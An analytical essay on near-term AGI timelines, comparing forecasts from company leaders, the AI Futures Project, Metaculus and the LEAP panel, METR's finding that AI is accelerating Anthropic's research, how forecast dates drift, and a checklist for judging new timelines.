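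The Yokkaichi project shows roughly how much time an AI could save by doing the engineering. The project took 31 months, from August 2020 to March 2023. If the operators' six-month review came directly before the 35-day test, building, training and checking the model took the first 11 months. The review took the next six, and the AI then ran the column for about 14 months, apart from a shutdown, before ENEOS formally adopted it. An AI that did all the engineering instantly would have cut the project to 20 months. That remaining time was spent watching the controller work, partly to see how it performed through a winter and a summer, and a more intelligent AI could not have shortened that seasonal testing.

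That calculation is for the first plant of its kind, where caution made sense. Operators of a tenth plant might rely on evidence from the other nine and skip most of the trial, as a hospital doesn't repeat a drug's clinical trials before prescribing it. The time saved would depend on how similar the plants were, and Google's method had to be adapted considerably for other buildings. Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate of decades therefore looks too long for software and for plants that closely resemble one another, but plausible for old factories with unusual equipment, because each installation is partly new.

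## Weighing today's near-term AGI timelines

Most current AGI forecasts concern what AI will be able to do, not how fast factories and offices will adopt it. In late 2026, forecast dates ranged from the end of that year to the middle of the century. Some of that spread comes from differences in the forecasts' targets and conditions. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether AI has begun to speed up its own development, and how large that effect will become.

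### Who forecasts what

Company leaders gave the earliest dates, mostly in interviews and speeches in early 2026. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* collects several of them, but it isn't a careful source. It calls 2033 the "median expert estimate", although that date came from Metaculus users, and it gives researchers' date for HLMI as 2040 instead of 2047. Few leaders define their target, but Dario Amodei has described what he calls "powerful AI". MIT Technology Review Insights' *The road to artificial general intelligence* (2025), sponsored by the chip designer Arm, lists some of its properties, including Nobel-level ability in a field and the autonomy to work towards goals instead of only answering questions.

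The AI Futures Project forecasts several stages separately. The first, the Automated Coder, covers only software engineering. A Superhuman AI Researcher could take over AI research, and a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The blogger thezvi quotes the group's forecasts from November 2026 in *Quickly, There’s No Time*. The *State of AI Report* made nine predictions that autumn. Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the last is simply "AGI 2027", with no definition.

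| Forecaster | Target | Date and probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, January 2026 | AGI | End of 2026 | xAI's infrastructure grows as planned |
| Dario Amodei, January 2026 | AGI | Likely within a few years, possibly by 2027 | None given |
| Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, February 2026 | Human-level performance on most professional tasks | Within 12 to 18 months, so by August 2027 | None given |
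| *State of AI Report*, October 2026 | AGI, undefined | 2027 | None given |
| AI Futures authors, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures authors, November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, early 2026 | AGI | About 50% by 2030 | None given |
| Traders on the prediction market Kalshi, January 2026 | AGI, achieved by OpenAI | 40% by 2030 | None given |
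| Metaculus users, July 2026 | "First general" AI | 50% by October 2032 | None given |
| Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI | AGI | About ten years away | None given |
| Superforecasters on the LEAP panel, April–May 2026 | The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI | 50% by 2047 | The panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists |
| Experts on the LEAP panel, April–May 2026 | The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI | 50% by 2050 | The panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists |

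The table leaves out two well-known sceptics because neither has given a clear date. Marcus writes only that "even if we have 10-20 years, it's not a lot". Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence. Marcus's 10 to 20 years and Karpathy's decade both end before 2050, so two of the best-known critics of short timelines seem to expect AGI sooner than the panel's median expert.

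The widest gap between carefully stated forecasts is between the AI Futures forecasters and the LEAP panel, and their definitions don't explain it. TED-AI has to match top experts, whereas the institute's AGI only has to beat the 90th-percentile professional. The institute also requires the system to be on sale at a limited price and a majority of the panel to accept it, which could add a few years but hardly twenty. Timing explains a little more, because the panel answered by 11 May 2026, before most of the evidence that led the AI Futures forecasters to revise their forecasts in November.

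The AI Futures forecasts assume that nobody slows down AI development, so the overall chance of TED-AI arriving by a given date is lower than they suggest. Suppose TED-AI has a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 without a slowdown, and there is a 30% chance that companies or governments slow down enough to prevent it. The overall chance is then 35%. A slowdown is a real possibility, since Amodei called for one in September 2026. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. The forecasters adopted their condition only in August. According to AI Futures Project posts, they hadn't thought much before then about whether their dates allowed for a slowdown, so their older and newer forecasts aren't perfectly comparable.

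### How one person's date becomes another's

Press reports often confuse the stages of AI development in the AI Futures Project's forecasts. The Japanese technology editor 一色 reports in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る* that the project's December 2025 model gave May 2031 as a typical date for the Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. The article's headline, however, gives the Automated Coder's year, 2031, as the date for AGI.

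*Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported in October 2026 that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034 that January. The year 2034 matches the model's date for superintelligence. Kokotajlo's own median for the Automated Coder had been late 2029, but he moved it to mid-2028 in April (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) and slightly earlier again in August. A reader of Voss's article would think that Kokotajlo had become much more cautious, although his timelines had shortened over most of the year.

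The "2027" in the original scenario is a similar problem. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the scenario's overall timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, while Lifland's was 2031.

### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

If AI helps to build better AI, each generation could arrive sooner than the last, and forecasts based on past trends would put AGI too late. This is the best argument for AGI in the next few years. It assumes only that present trends continue while AI does more of the work behind them, so it doesn't depend on a new idea.

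For most of 2026, much of the evidence came from developers' own estimates of how much AI helped them. Anthropic's staff put the speed-up in coding at 1.25 times for a September 2025 model and 4 times for the Mythos preview in April 2026. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a median among heavy users of Claude Code and the second is a geometric mean. A METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In a May review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its sample size and question framing.

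*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* shows how to turn such estimates into a date for the Automated Coder. Call the speed-up in coding *u*. The method assumes that *u* − 1, the extra speed from AI, doubles at regular intervals:

> Months to wait = doubling time × log₂((*u* needed − 1) ÷ (*u* now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current speed-up of 2, a speed-up of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months. The extra speed (the speed-up minus 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table keeps the target of 20 and changes the other inputs.

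| Speed-up in August 2026 | Doubling time | Wait | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times (Anthropic's staff survey) | 3.5 months | 9 months | May 2027 |
| 2 times (Kokotajlo's median) | 5 months | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 1.04 times (roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound) | 5 months | 44 months | April 2030 |

The dates differ by three years, depending largely on how much one trusts programmers' estimates of their own speed. Kokotajlo was struck that calculations based on revenue and on time horizons gave much the same date as this one. This agreement offers limited reassurance because the authors chose the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

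### What METR found inside Anthropic

Better evidence came on 5 November 2026. Anthropic had given METR access to internal data from mid-August to late October, including results for unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

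An index that Anthropic uses to combine many benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that the acceleration wasn't caused by faster growth in training computation, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72.

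Anthropic's estimates had been lower than METR's. In September it had found no sustained doubling of its pace, and in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 it put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. A later estimate, published with Haiku 5.5, was 1.7 times. The blogger thezvi explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer unreleased models. With only the public models, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. Outsiders who follow public benchmarks may therefore notice an acceleration months late.

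The finding surprised several people who had studied the question, including Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who had expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Kokotajlo had given about a 4% chance that benchmark trends would accelerate as they did. Lifland moved his median for the Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027.

There are good reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR's researchers disagreed about parts of the evidence. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement.

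Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining the speed-up would help other companies go faster too. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was helping.

Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so it had a financial reason to appear to be moving fast. But METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. That makes deliberate exaggeration less likely, at least in August.

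### Why a doubled pace doesn't settle the date

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence. Even if the estimate is right, the company may not be moving 12 times as fast. Suppose AI makes 55% of the research process 12 times as fast and leaves the other 45%, such as waiting for experiments to run, unchanged. A job that used to take 100 days would then take 45 + 55/12, or about 50 days, so the pace would double. If AI made the first part instantaneous, the job would still take 45 days, so the pace could never exceed about 2.2 times the original.

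It therefore matters more whether AI can shorten the rest of the process than whether it can make programmers even faster. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computation or data over the next 12 months, but its researchers had changed their minds about this several times and weren't confident. They also found that staff still used AI mainly as an assistant, with some signs that AI working alone would soon contribute more.

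If the pace of AI progress doubled and then stayed constant, most forecasts would move forward by less than recent headlines suggest. The LEAP experts' 2050 date implies that AGI is 24 years away at the old pace. At twice that pace, it would be 12 years away, in 2038. In November, Lifland's earlier date of about 2030 for a Superhuman AI Researcher was between three and four years away. Halving that wait gives 2028, but his new date is 2027, so it must depend on the pace rising further, especially since the old date already allowed for some acceleration. METR measured the doubling at one company, but the further rise is a forecast.

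### The case for later dates

Sceptics' best recent evidence comes from the work people give to AI. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Naam, uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. From June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. Naam thinks benchmarks leave out the messiness of ordinary work because their tasks need to be clearly scorable.

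This is compatible with METR's result, which concerns well-specified tasks at Anthropic, because Naam looked at everyday research at OpenAI and had no comparable data from Anthropic. Staff may also give a better model harder jobs of the same length, which would hide some of its improvement. But a Superhuman AI Researcher would have to do messy everyday research, so Naam's measure is closer than a benchmark to the ability being forecast. Four months of data from one company is too little to establish a trend, but if the gap keeps widening through 2027, the early dates will be hard to defend.

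Marcus objects that language models have no stable model of the world and are poor at judging how likely their own beliefs are to be true. Some of the failures he lists already look outdated, but the second weakness would matter a great deal on long tasks. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance each hour of making a mistake that it never notices and that ruins the task. Its chance of getting through a 167-hour working month without such a mistake is 0.99¹⁶⁷, or 19%. To reach 80%, it would have to cut the hourly risk to about 0.13%.

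The same arithmetic can support an early date. Cutting the hourly risk by a factor of seven or eight raises success on a month-long task from 19% to 80%, and an AI that learned to find and correct its mistakes wouldn't need to avoid them so often. Much of the disagreement between Marcus and AI Futures is over whether developers can do this in one year or ten.

Chips and electricity could also limit progress. The AI Futures model of December 2025 allowed for power shortages, delays in building data centres and the supply of chips, which helps explain why its dates were later than the scenario's 2027. METR's view that nothing would stop progress for 12 months is relevant to a forecast for 2027, but it is weak evidence about 2030 or later, because developers could run short of chips after several years of progress.

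On balance, the evidence supports faster AI progress than most panels assumed in spring 2026. It supports AGI by the end of 2027 much less strongly, because that would require the acceleration to continue, to spread from well-specified tasks to messy ones, and to hit no physical limit before then.

### Do the dates keep receding?

Critics often complain that AGI is always the same number of years away. To test this for any forecaster, compare how far the predicted date has moved with how much time has passed:

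> Drift = change in predicted date ÷ time passed

The drift is 0 if the predicted date never moves, +1 if AGI is always predicted to be ten years away, and negative if the predicted date moves earlier.

A forecaster whose drift is +1 can still be consistent. Someone who gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in any year, as long as it hasn't arrived already, will always put the median 13.5 years away, so the median date moves one year later every year. Someone who is sure that AGI will come within 20 years, with every year equally likely, starts with a median of ten years. If five years pass without AGI, she should expect it within the remaining 15, which moves her median date 2.5 years later and makes her drift +0.5. Drift between 0 and +1 is therefore normal when the only news is that AGI hasn't arrived. Higher drift suggests disappointing progress or a change of mind, and negative drift suggests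 that progress has been faster than the forecaster expected.

| Forecast | Earlier date | Later date | Time passed | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, HLMI | 2061 (2016) | 2042 (December 2024) | About 8.5 years | −2.2 |
| Metaculus users, "first general" AI | June 2033 (October 2025) | October 2032 (July 2026) | 9 months | −0.9 |
| Metaculus users, "weakly general" AI | October 2027 (October 2025) | August 2028 (July 2026) | 9 months | +1.1 |
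| Lifland, AGI | 2031 (April 2025) | 2033 (July 2025) | 3 months | +8 |
| Kokotajlo, Automated Coder | Late 2029 (around January 2026) | Mid-2028 (April 2026) | 3 months | −6 |
| Musk, AI smarter than any human, then AGI | End of 2025 (2024) | End of 2026 (January 2026) | 1 to 2 years | +0.5 to +1 |

The complaint fits Musk fairly well, though he has described the target in different ways. It doesn't fit the researchers, or the Metaculus users' date for the harder kind of general AI. The Metaculus date for "weakly general" AI moved later even while AI was beating forecasts on most benchmarks. One plausible reason is that the question requires a single system to pass four particular tests, and developers gain little by arranging them.

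The readings from three-month periods show how unstable a date can be, but Kokotajlo's longer record is better evidence of its long-run direction. In December 2022 his median for AGI was 2027. The group's range of 35–65% for TED-AI before 2028 suggests medians around the end of 2027. Over almost four years the date has probably moved about a year later, a drift of roughly +0.25 years per year, although in between it moved considerably later and then earlier again.

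Repeated revisions in one direction are a different warning sign. A forecaster who can tell that her next revision will probably make the date earlier should make that revision now. Researchers' date for HLMI moved earlier in each of the three surveys after 2016, which could mean that they react too slowly to progress. Three moves are weak evidence, since three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time. In 2025 the AI Futures forecasters made their dates later, and in April, August and November 2026 they made them earlier. Thezvi criticizes people who changed their forecasts after METR's report for reacting too slowly, arguing that Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months.

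A forecast date that moves later is not the same as a record of failed predictions, and assessments of company leaders' records differ. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five forecasts by September 2026 and marked only one as correct. Claims by Musk, Altman and Amodei about 2025 were among the misses. Todd, by contrast, judged leaders only slightly too optimistic. The ledger will tend to find failures because it collects "the loudest public predictions" and gives no credit for a near miss. Neither assessment justifies treating a leader's AGI date as a median, since most leaders gave no probability.

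### A worked example from the 2022 tournament

One way to use a track record is to give more weight to the people who did better. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. If *w* is the weight on the experts, the combined forecast is:

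> *w* × 9% + (1 − *w*) × 1%

Weighting the experts and superforecasters equally gives 5%. The experts were less wrong about the four AI results that are now known, which is an argument for giving them more weight. If the experts gave those results *k* times the probability that the superforecasters did, someone who had trusted the two groups equally should now give the experts a weight of *k* ÷ (1 + *k*).

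| How to treat the four AI results | *k* | Weight on experts | Chance of AGI by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 1 | 50% | 5% |
| Count them as one test | 2.5 | 72% | 6.7% |
| Count them as four independent tests | 65 | 98.5% | 8.9% |

(The 2.5 is the ratio of the groups' average probabilities, 24.6% and 9.7%. The 65 comes from multiplying the four separate ratios.)

Even the strongest reading of the record gives less than 9%, because a weighted average can't be higher than the highest forecast in it. Anyone who gives AGI by 2030 a 30% or 50% chance needs evidence that neither group had in October 2022.

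There is plenty of such evidence. Progress surprised both groups, so a reader should ask how much each would have raised its own forecast, as well as shifting weight from one group to the other. If everything that has happened since 2022 were five times as likely in a world that gets AGI by 2030 as in one that doesn't, the superforecasters' 1% would rise to 4.8% and the experts' 9% to 33%. Combining these with the weights from the single-test row gives 25%. For the combined forecast to reach 50%, the evidence would have to be about 18 times as likely in the world with AGI by 2030.

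Someone who thinks that METR's finding and the recent mathematical results would be very surprising unless AGI were close could reasonably use a factor of 18. Someone who has watched benchmark scores rise for years with little change in the economy might use three, which gives 17%. The tournament can't show which factor is right, but the calculation shows that a confident forecast of AGI by 2030 depends much more on events since 2022 than on the forecasters' record.

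Even the reweighting is open to question, because participants' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. The long-term forecasts covered catastrophes by 2100 rather than dates for AGI, but the result still weakens the assumption that people who were better at predicting exam scores will be better at predicting AGI. It wouldn't be an obvious mistake to ignore the four results and keep the 5% as a starting point.

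### A checklist for a new timeline

1. Find the forecaster's own statement and its date. If a news report gives a year for "AGI", check whether the original gave it for automated coding or superintelligence instead.
2. Write down what the system must be able to do, at what cost, and who will decide whether it has arrived. Without these, "AGI 2027" can be an interesting opinion but nobody can grade it.
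3. Look for a probability. Treat a date without one as unclear, since it might be a median, the most likely year, a company goal or the earliest year the speaker thinks possible.
4. Remove the conditions before comparing forecasts. Multiply a probability that assumes no slowdown by the chance of no slowdown, then add whatever chance remains if one happens.
5. Find the same person's earlier dates for the same milestone and calculate the drift. If it is close to +1, ask whether the forecaster really thinks the chance is the same every year.
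6. Change the input that the forecast depends on most to another value that informed people defend. If the date moves by three years, quote the range.
7. Check whether the evidence comes from benchmarks, people's estimates of their own productivity or completed work, and whether anybody outside the company could examine it.
8. Compare the date with a forecast from somebody who disagrees, and find the fact that would bring them together. In late 2026, one such fact is whether AI's success on long, messy research tasks starts to keep pace with its benchmark scores.
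9. Ask what the forecaster expects to see within 12 months, write the answer down, and look again on that date.
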